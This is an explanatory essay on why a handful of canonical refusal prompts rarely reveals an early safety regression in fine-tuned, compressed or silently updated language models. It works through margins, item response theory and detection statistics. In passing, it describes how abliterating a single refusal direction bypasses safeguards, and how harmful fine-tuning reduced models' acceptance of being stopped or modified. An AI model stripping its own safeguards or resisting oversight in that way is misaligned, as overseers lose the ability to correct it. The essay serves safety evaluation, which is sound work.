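# Why quick safety spot checks miss early regression in language models

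## What is a safety regression, and what does a quick check test?

A safety regression occurs when someone changes a language model and the new version behaves less safely than the old one. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is something that worked in one version of a program and fails in the next. Programmers rerun their old tests after each edit to find regressions. People who change language models often do a quicker check. They type in a few notorious requests, such as how to build a bomb or write a virus, see that the model still declines, and conclude that the change hasn't made it less safe. How far that conclusion holds depends on where the refusals came from and how the change affected them.

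### Where safe behaviour comes from

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) to make later predictions slightly better. The pretrained model writes fluently and has little tendency to decline requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

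*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers pair harmful queries with refusals in safety training. The model learns to refuse in response to cues in the wording. Some of those cues are harmless, so safety-trained models also refuse some innocent questions. Good conduct covers more than refusing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training that aims to align the model with a written constitution of values.

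*The Alignment Veto* (2025) followed one open model, OLMo-32B, through its training stages and found that refusals rose from the pretrained model through fine-tuning and preference training. The accuracy of the answers it did give went up as well. So the training seems to have put a gate in front of the model's knowledge and left the knowledge in place. (The questions concerned culture, so the result does not tell us how firmly the gate holds against requests for weapons.)

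Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, or a snapshot in Anthropic's terminology. A safety score describes one checkpoint run under particular settings. It holds for a later version only if nothing relevant has changed.

### What can change afterwards

*SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement for fine-tuning. The provider does the safety training once and hosts the model, the customer uploads a file of examples, and the service runs a second, much lighter round of training on that file without repeating the expensive reinforcement learning. The provider assumes that the model's refusals will survive, but Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) warns that even harmless data can weaken them.

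Compression, another common change, lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model declines) fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A team that checked only text quality would have approved all nine. Milder formats, with about five bits per weight or more, changed the refusal rate by less than three points, and *SafeStart* (2026) cites evidence that quantizing weights is close to neutral for most models. The effect on safety therefore depends heavily on the method, and Kadadekar tested only small models, with at most about seven billion parameters.

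In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see. The provider may have changed the model's weights, a safety filter, the rules that route questions to different models, or the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. All nine providers in their sample offered dated version names, but only two published a central list matching general product names to dated versions. Customers decide when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software library, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, but the provider can make that decision for a hosted model.

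*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, under the same model name, using conversations with a simulated user who was becoming delusional. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. This was an improvement, but a customer who relied on the name alone would have had no more warning if the behaviour had got worse.

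Whether a change counts as a regression depends on which model it is compared with and which refusals disappear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour compared with Opus 5, but an improvement over Mythos 5. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of pruning, one model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones before pruning, and 50% and 6% after pruning and one kind of repair training. A count of all refusals would combine the safety regression on unsafe prompts with the gain for users on benign ones.

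### Why the same question can get different answers

A model does not look up a stored reply. For each next token (a word or part of a word) it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. With scores $z$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

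$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose, as a great simplification, that a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and that the odds favour refusal by 20 to 1 at temperature 1. The model then refuses about 95% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 400 to 1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top candidate, so the model refuses every time. The weights are identical in all three cases, but a tester at temperature 0 will not see that the model complies about one time in twenty at temperature 1.

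Real models do respond differently to the same harmful prompt from one run to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the sampling temperature and random seed. An AI judge labeled each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different labels on different runs. Some of that variation came from hedged replies, and when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts with inconsistent labels dropped from 25% to 11%. A little also came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical texts.

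### Ten prompts, ten refusals

An imaginary team at an online retailer fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model on several thousand customer-service conversations about refunds, late parcels and lost passwords. This is benign fine-tuning, since nothing in the data is harmful. After training, an engineer opens a chat window and asks once for each of ten things that no assistant should supply, such as bomb instructions, a computer virus and a way to use a stolen credit card. The model refuses all ten, and the team ships it.

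Each of her ten questions is a probe, a test prompt whose answer someone scores. They are all canonical prompts, which are well-known, plainly harmful requests of the kind that safety training covers most heavily. Her test is a spot check, a short, informal test in which a person tries a handful of probes, usually once each, and reads the replies.

Informal testing of this kind is common. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and 12 described starting with "vibe checks", unstructured trials that rely on the tester's impression. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical people, and 82% had judged models by trying their own prompts. Some keep a personal set of prompts for this purpose. Both studies dealt mainly with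 whether a model is useful, so they don't show how often people rely on informal testing to check safety.

The engineer chose those ten questions because they come to mind first and the replies are easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a model has refused to give bomb instructions, but assessing its reply to someone asking about extreme dieting may take an expert. The questions also resemble the examples from which the model learned to refuse, because the people who wrote the training data had the same notorious dangers in mind. That last point is an inference, since developers mostly keep their training data private, but it fits what Xue and colleagues describe.

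### The claim in steps

The case against the engineer's check runs as follows.

1. Spot checks consist mostly of canonical prompts.
2. Canonical prompts test the behaviours that safety training reinforced most.
3. When later changes wear safety away, the most reinforced behaviours go last.
4. A model can therefore pass the check after it has already lost safe behaviour elsewhere, so a pass is weak evidence about everything the check left out.

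A quick check can also miss a small regression for purely statistical reasons, regardless of which behaviors models lose first. If a model refuses a prompt almost every time, it will probably refuse again even if it has become slightly worse. Running ten such prompts once each is therefore very unlikely to reveal a small loss.

Both arguments give the engineer reason to distrust the ten refusals, but they have different remedies. If the only problem is sample size, she could run each of her ten prompts a thousand times, and a small loss would begin to show. If canonical refusals stay intact while others fail, repetition won't help until late in the regression, so she needs different prompts.

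Each step in the list is an empirical claim that could be false. For example, the link between canonical prompts and heavy reinforcement is uncertain. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that prompts with words such as "hack" or "bomb" drew somewhat steadier verdicts (a weak correlation of 0.18). Requests about self-harm drew the same verdict on 99% of runs on average, compared with only 57% for requests for copyrighted text. Heavy training on notorious dangers would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how ambiguous the requests are, whatever the amount of training.

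The order in which refusals are lost is the most contestable part of the claim. One could argue that flat refusals would go first, because customer-service data reward the model for helping with everything, and flat refusal contradicts that most directly. Different refusals also may not be able to fail separately. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers removed a single direction, a pattern in the model's internal calculations, from the weights and reliably got past the safeguards. If all refusals depend on one such mechanism, damage to it should also show on canonical prompts, and passing them would be stronger evidence of safety than the claim allows.

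However, a model that behaves well on plain requests can behave much worse in other situations. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 99% of single messages that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm, but Anthropic judged its behaviour appropriate throughout in only 69% of longer conversations on the subject. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first, although the two tests use different standards and compare situations within one model, not a model before and after a change.

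### Collapse and early erosion

The value of the engineer's ten refusals also depends on what she wants to rule out. A spot check can reasonably detect a collapse, in which the model loses most of its refusals at once. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruning cut refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%. Even at 51%, a model would refuse all ten of a set of independent prompts only about once in 840 attempts. Ten refusals would be more likely if the model still refused canonical prompts more often than the average unsafe prompt, but the engineer would probably notice that something had gone badly wrong.

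Early erosion means small losses, often in a few areas, while most behaviour is still intact. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) associates gradual shifts with quantization and collapse with pruning. However, Kadadekar's loss of 68 points came from quantization, so the compression method doesn't reliably predict which one a team will face. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, describes the danger of quiet model updates as "slight wrongness, consistently, across a large volume of interactions". Its example is a travel assistant that starts occasionally ignoring an instruction to list non-stop flights first, and continues for weeks before anyone notices the pattern.

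Anthropic reports that, on a large set of harmful requests in seven languages and without a system prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 replied harmlessly 97.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 5, 96.3%. The difference is well outside the stated margins of error. But on ten prompts drawn at random from such a set, the older model would reply harmlessly to all ten about 77% of the time and the newer one about 69%, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. Anthropic traced the gap mainly to questions about illegal substances and disordered eating, where the newer model sometimes gave more practical detail than it should have. Both models scored 100% on plainly harmful requests about child safety.

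## Why does a prompt the model always passes reveal so little?

A model that declines a request every time may be doing so by a wide distance or a narrow one, and the replies look the same either way. A tester who wants to tell these cases apart needs a measure of how strongly the model prefers the safe answer. A convenient one is the margin, the natural logarithm of the odds of a safe answer. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $P$, its margin on that prompt is

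$$m = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Odds of 20 to 1 give a margin of about 3, and even odds give 0. The margin is negative if the model usually complies. Solving for $P$ gives the pass probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Its slope is the change in the pass rate per unit of margin:

$$\frac{dP}{dm} = \frac{e^{-m}}{(1+e^{-m})^2} = P(1-P)$$

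The slope is greatest, at 0.25, when the model passes half the time, and shrinks towards zero as $P$ approaches 1. Losing 0.1 of margin lowers the pass rate by about 2.5 percentage points on a prompt the model passes half the time, but by less than 0.03 of a point on one it passes 99.75% of the time. A prompt near the top of the curve is a saturated probe, because its score barely changes when the model loses a little margin. A borderline prompt, on which the unchanged model sometimes gives the safe answer and sometimes doesn't, lies on the steep part of the curve.

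### The same loss on two prompts

Suppose the retailer's fine-tuning lowered the model's margin by 2 on every harmful request. On the engineer's bomb question, the margin fell from 6 to 4, so the refusal rate fell from 99.75% to 98.2%. If all ten of her prompts are like this one and she asks each of them once, the model has about an 83% chance of passing all ten, compared with about 98% before the fine-tuning. She will most likely see ten refusals and ship the model, even though its margin on these prompts has fallen by a third.

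On a borderline prompt with a margin of 0, the same loss lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 12%. Ten such prompts would get about five refusals before the change and about one after.

| Margin before | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after losing 2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.75% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
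| 0 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 38.1 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 10.1 |

For a loss this large, the best prompts are those the model initially passes slightly more than half the time, because it then crosses the steepest part of the curve as it becomes less safe. Prompts the model already fails are as uninformative as those it always passes.

Every row loses the same amount of margin, so the example does not assume that canonical refusals are forgotten last. Even if they weakened somewhat faster than the others, the engineer's bomb question would still be the less sensitive check. It would have to lose about 5.5 of margin, nearly three times as much as the borderline prompt, to show the same 38-point drop. So when a model passes canonical prompts but fails borderline ones after a change, that pattern alone is no evidence of which refusals it forgot first.

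A drop of 1.6 points is hard to see in a test, but it can matter in use. Reducing the margin by 2 multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whatever the prompt's starting margin. If ten thousand people asked the model the bomb question, about 25 would get an unsafe answer before the change and about 180 after it.

### How much one answer is worth

One could object that a saturated probe has an advantage of its own. Because the model almost never fails it, a single failure is startling, whereas a failure on a borderline prompt is routine. This is true, and statisticians have a quantity that takes it into account. Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown number, here the margin. For a pass-or-fail answer it equals the square of the slope divided by the variance of the answer. The variance is also $P(1-P)$, so

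$$I = \frac{[P(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = P(1-P)$$

As the prompt saturates, the squared signal shrinks faster than the noise. The information per answer is about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, compared with 0.25 at a margin of 0. One answer to the borderline prompt is about as useful for detecting a small loss as a hundred answers to the bomb question.

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, adds a second property of the prompt. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They treated each model as a test-taker with an ability $\theta$ and each prompt as a test item, and estimated the probability of a safe answer as

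$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. The discrimination $a$ determines how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. In this notation the margin is $a(\theta-b)$, and the information that one answer gives about ability is

$$I(\theta) = a^2P(1-P)$$

A good probe therefore needs high discrimination, $a$, as well as a pass rate near 50%. If a model's answer depends mostly on something unrelated to safety, such as how it reads an ambiguous word, $a$ is close to zero and the answer reveals little about the model's safety. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' fits, discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Because the formula squares discrimination, two prompts with the same pass rate can differ about a hundredfold in how much they reveal.

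Difficulty is relative to the model, so the same prompt can be borderline for one model and saturated for another. At the extreme, the researchers discarded items on which all their models got the same result, because such items hold no information about differences between those models. They also point out that when nearly every model passes an item, the usual estimate of its difficulty runs off towards minus infinity. A tester has the same trouble with a saturated probe. After a hundred passes in a hundred attempts, a margin of 5 and a margin of 15 are both quite plausible, and these leave very different amounts of safety to lose before anyone would notice. (The study compares different models with one another. Using its formula for one model before and after a change assumes that the prompts which separate models also register changes within a model.)

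The formula is for individual prompts and can mislead if a tester uses it on the average score of a whole test. If the model always refuses half the requests in a test and never refuses the rest, the score is 50%, but the test contains no borderline prompts. To find borderline prompts, a tester has to run each prompt repeatedly, as Larsen did with 20 runs per prompt.

### Where the argument can fail

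The S-shaped curve follows from the definition of the margin, so no experiment could refute it. But the argument also assumes that a change lowers the margin by similar amounts on different prompts, which could be wrong. Further training plausibly works somewhat like that, because it adjusts weights that many answers share, but some other faults don't.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an infrastructure fault at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If a fault of that size removed every refusal from the requests it touched and left the others alone, the refusal rate would fall from 99.75% to about 84% on the bomb question, and from 50% to 42% on the borderline prompt. The drop is larger on the bomb question, where results also vary less by chance. The engineer's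 ten questions would all pass only about 17% of the time. Prompts the model almost always passes are good at detecting faults that switch safety off completely for a fraction of users, so a test set made only of borderline prompts would be a poor replacement for them.

### Tied answers at temperature zero

Lowering the temperature increases the contrast between saturated and borderline prompts. If a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and the two scores differ by $g$, the margin at temperature $T$ is $g/T$. This margin grows as the temperature falls, unless the scores are tied and it stays at 0.

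Chauvin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a model's whole vocabulary. They wanted to help customers of a hosted model find out cheaply whether the provider has changed it, when the customers see only the text that comes back. Their analysis considers the first token of a reply and a small nudge to the weights, of size $\varepsilon$, in some direction. A tester collects $n$ replies to one prompt and applies the best possible statistical test, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. For small nudges and many replies, the probability of missing the change is approximately

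$$\Phi\left(1.645 - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio. All the influence of the prompt and the temperature is in the SNR. If it is zero, the tester misses 95% of changes, which is no better than raising alarms at random. When only two tokens are in the running, the general formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^2P(1-P)$$

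where $d$ is the rate at which the nudge moves the two scores apart. This is the information formula of item response theory again, with $d/T$ as the discrimination.

As the temperature falls, $1/T^2$ grows. If one token leads by a gap $g$, however, $P(1-P)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-g/T}$, which is faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the SNR goes to zero and the prompt loses all power to detect small changes. If two tokens are tied, $P(1-P)$ stays at one quarter and the SNR grows without limit. With $d$ set to 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the squared SNR of the tied prompt from 0.25 to 25, but reduces that of a prompt with a gap of 6 from 0.0025 to about $10^{-24}$. The theorem covers ties among any number of tokens, as long as the nudge doesn't move all the tied scores by the same amount, which holds for almost every direction.

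When a model clearly favors one token on a prompt, a small change to the model narrows or widens that token's lead but leaves the output the same. On a tied prompt, the model returns one token or another at random. Almost any small change puts one of them slightly ahead, and at a temperature near zero only that one then appears. The researchers call these tied prompts Border Inputs. An engineer who runs her check at temperature 0 on prompts the model always passes won't learn much, even from a thousand repeats of each question, until the lead is gone.

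Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but Chauvin and colleagues found many in practice. They attribute these ties to the rounding of scores in computer arithmetic and to small variations in the calculation between runs. They call their method B3IT.

1. Send many very short, arbitrary prompts to the model, three times each, at temperature 0.
2. Keep the prompts that returned more than one answer. These are the Border Inputs.
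3. Ask five of them 50 times each, to record how often each answer appears.
4. Later, ask each of the five three more times and measure how far the answers have moved from the record.

The first test of B3IT used nine open models with up to nine billion parameters, altered by known amounts through fine-tuning, pruning and random noise. Each method's score measured how well it ranked changed models above unchanged ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. B3IT scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best earlier method that needs only output text scored 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67, about thirty times as much. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the fine-tuning was a single step on a single example. Asking five prompts ten times each worked better than asking one prompt 50 times.

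They then looked for Border Inputs on 131 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model), covering 78 models from 34 providers. About 78% of the endpoints had at least one. They had chosen cheap endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the most expensive models. They also monitored an earlier set of 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

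The method has a serious limit for safety testing because it detects any kind of change. Border Inputs are arbitrary scraps of text, and a tie between two possible next words has nothing to do with harm. A safety regression, a safety improvement and perhaps a new graphics card can all break the tie. A customer of a hosted model can rerun safety tests when that happens, but the retailer's engineer would learn nothing from it, because she changed the model herself. Border Inputs also don't carry over from one model to another, so a customer who accepts an update may have to search for new ones.

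Borderline safety prompts have a milder form of the same weakness. If a model's refusal rate on a prompt starts at 50%, a slight change in its general caution, or in how it interprets an ambiguous request, can move that rate. A drop in refusals on such prompts is good evidence that the model has changed, but not necessarily that the change is harmful.

### Do developers' own tests have this problem?

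The largest developers test refusals with thousands of prompts, but a larger test doesn't change the slope of the curve, and they have run into saturation too. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that its standard test of forbidden requests "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". It said it would stop publishing the results and use a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, which are mostly multi-turn conversations.

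By July 2026 the replacement was well established. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes conversations that the company built around cases its existing models had handled poorly. Scores in the card range from 0.585 to 1.000, so a drop can show. On gore, the score fell from 0.831 for GPT-5.4 to 0.800 for GPT-5.5 and 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family. Even a perfect score can drop visibly between versions. Three earlier models had perfect scores on extremism, and GPT-5.5 then scored 0.925. The published extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, in which case GPT-5.5 failed four of them.

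Anthropic also tried harder prompts, with less success. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported harmless replies to 99.64% of plainly harmful requests and called its standard tests nearly saturated, though still useful for catching clear regressions. Because saturation limited what the tests could uncover, the company generated a harder set with less explicit wording. For example, it removed an open reference to sex work from one prompt, which became a question about how to reach isolated young people with offers of housing and jobs. Opus 4.6 still gave harmless replies 99.18% of the time, so the rewording barely lowered its pass rate.

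The same exercise on harmless requests shows how much a prompt's difficulty depends on the model. When Anthropic added elaborate justifications and academic framing to innocent questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of needless refusals rose from 0.09% on the standard set to 8.50% on the new one. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the new prompts, so almost none of them were useful for testing it, though many were for Sonnet 4.5.

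Scores on standard tests aren't always near 100%, however. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported 94.67% harmless replies without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one it uses on its consumer site. The company says it grades this test strictly to see more kinds of failure. In one case the model declined to name a drug dose but then gave specific details about injecting more safely. Someone reading quickly might have counted that reply as a refusal. Strict grading and removing the system prompt both leave more room for a regression to show. Anthropic changes the contents of the test between releases, so the fall from 99.64% for Opus 4.6 doesn't measure lost safety.

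Longer conversations also leave more room to detect a change. In Anthropic's child safety tests, Claude Opus 5 scored perfectly on single requests, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in 86% of conversations with a simulated user who gradually steered towards harm. The margin of error was four points either way, so a small regression could still go unnoticed.

Harder test sets also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. On one of the newer tests Astra scored 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and on another it reached 99.99%. Older models' scores on hard sets also need careful interpretation. OpenAI notes that it built one set of attacks specifically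 to get past earlier models, so low scores for those models were to be expected. When a developer picks prompts because the old model failed them, part of any apparent improvement in the new model will come from that choice.

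## How large a regression can a short check miss?

Ten refusals out of ten do not show that a model always refuses. They put a ceiling on how often it can plausibly fail, and with ten prompts the ceiling is high. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from all the harmful requests she cares about, and the model fails on a fraction $p$ of those requests. If the prompts are independent, the model passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, a clean result rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

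$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten prompts this is 26%. Above about 30 prompts the bound is close to $3/n$, which is easier to remember.

A tester planning a check may want to know its minimum detectable change, the smallest true change that it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. If the old model never failed and one failure raises the alarm, this is the failure rate $p$ at which $1-(1-p)^n$ reaches 0.8.

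| Random prompts, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Smallest failure rate caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 14% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With ten random prompts, the retailer's engineer would catch a new failure rate of 15% four times out of five, but she would miss a failure rate of 1% nine times out of ten.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's estimate of a model's failure rate. If a model passes 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, the odds that it fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise about 14-fold. If it passes ten, they rise by 5%. Kaur uses such figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, and the argument is sound for failures as common as one in a hundred. But for a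 failure rate of one in ten thousand, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%.

Detecting a change is harder than setting an upper bound on one model's failure rate, because both the old and new scores contain noise. Kaur finds that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, it would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

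### Prompts chosen by hand

The engineer did not draw her prompts at random, so the 26% bound doesn't apply to the kinds of requests she left out. Suppose the fine-tuned model now gives dangerous answers to most questions about extreme dieting but still refuses other harmful requests. None of her ten questions is about dieting, so she will see ten refusals. Asking a thousand more questions about bombs and stolen cards would tighten the bound only for those topics.

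Kaur states formally that a clean result on prompts from one distribution bounds the failure rate on that distribution but not on a different one, because all the failures could be on prompts that the test almost never samples and users send constantly. To infer one rate from the other, a tester needs an assumption that links the two distributions. The engineer could assume, for instance, that refusals weaken together, so that weaker refusals on dieting questions would also show up on bomb questions. But if canonical refusals are the last to weaken, that assumption is false early in a regression, when she is relying on it.

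Public test sets have a version of the same problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. (Most of those queries were ordinary use. Benchmark prompts may be much closer to what malicious users type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such traffic to compare them with.)

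Similar prompts also carry less information than their number suggests. If a test contains families of $m$ related prompts, and answers within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 53 independent ones. Ten rewordings of the bomb question could give little more information than one.

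### A test that states its own precision

Few published safety comparisons report how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan set out to measure this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, some correct and some subtly harmful. He varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100% and kept the questions and the amount of training the same, so any difference between the resulting models should come from the harmful content. For most comparisons, the baseline was the model trained only on correct advice.

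He then tested the models on subjects other than medicine, with three sets of probes:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require.
- **Oversight:** 30 questions, also in six paraphrases, about whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 single questions from HarmBench, which a safe model refuses.

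Another language model classified the replies. Every model version answered every probe twice, so Kaplan could compare two sets of answers from the same model, where any difference is noise. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about three points across 40 combinations of model and settings. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance at the 5% level. A three-point change on a test of this size is therefore typical even when the model has not changed.

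Kaplan compared two versions by pairing their answers to each probe, which keeps differences in question difficulty from being mistaken for a difference between models. He estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question tend to get similar answers. In his data, that correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

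The minimum detectable change depends on the standard error, the typical size of the noise in the measured difference. A conventional two-sided test detects a change when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To be detected 80% of the time, a true change must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, so the minimum detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would have helped much less, because the classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

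With the self-interest set, the smallest drop Kaplan could detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. With the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The main reason is that each version gave only 70 answers to the harmful requests, compared with 360 on self-interest. A rough calculation for 70 independent answers near an 80% refusal rate puts the smallest detectable drop at about 19 points. Saturation doesn't explain the difference, since the unmodified Qwen refused 87% of the harmful requests, which left plenty of room for the rate to rise or fall. To detect a 5-point drop in refusals at the same noise level, Kaplan would have needed between 170 and 760 questions.

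His list of harmful requests was three and a half times as long as the engineer's, he made each request twice, and he had a baseline to compare with. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen model trained on correct advice had a refusal rate nearly nine points lower than the unmodified model's, but he still could not tell this drop from noise.

### Are high scores easier to measure?

One of Kaplan's results seems to contradict the argument that saturated probes are insensitive. The smallest detectable drop was about 3 points, on the model that started highest, at 95%. On Llama, which started at 63%, a drop had to reach nearly 11 points to be detected. Scores near 100% vary less by chance, so one could conclude that easy prompts make a more precise test.

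The comparison is misleading because a percentage point near the top of the scale represents more lost margin than one in the middle. Converting the drops to log-odds puts them on the same footing. From 95%, a fall of 3.2 points is a loss of

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.918}{0.082} \approx 0.53$$

| Self-interest test | Starting score | Smallest detectable drop | Same drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
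| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | 3.2 points | 0.53 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 points | 0.44 |
| Llama | about 63% | 10.8 points | 0.44 |

The apparent advantage of the high score disappears. If anything, the model has to lose slightly more margin before the test detects it.

However, borderline scores help less than the $P(1-P)$ formula predicts. If every probe had the same pass rate, the smallest detectable loss of margin would be less than half as large on Llama as on Qwen with reasoning on. The actual figures are 0.44 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. Correlated paraphrases, which were a bigger problem on Llama, account for some of the shortfall. Llama may also pass some questions nearly always and fail others nearly always, in which case its score of 63% doesn't mean that many questions are borderline. Such variation between questions also makes converting an average score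 to log-odds only approximate.

### The same model with its reasoning switched off

Qwen3.5-9B can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off to save time and money. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned weights both ways. The table shows how the share of safe answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice. (He trained Llama, which has no reasoning phase, on fewer mixtures.)

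| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen looked unchanged with reasoning on. The 90% confidence interval for the change stayed within three points of zero, so the result wasn't simply due to too few test questions. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer safe answers. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Readings of its internal activations also changed with the share of harmful training answers.

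A tester who used only the default setting could have asked ten thousand questions and become very confident that nothing had changed, because the regression was in a different configuration. Asking more questions reduces uncertainty only about the configuration being tested.

Reasoning pushed every version towards the top of the scale, but this ceiling effect explains only part of the contrast. With reasoning off, the score fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, a loss of about 1.7 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the baseline scored 96.6%, and the same loss in log-odds would have lowered that score by about 12 points, which Kaplan could easily have detected.

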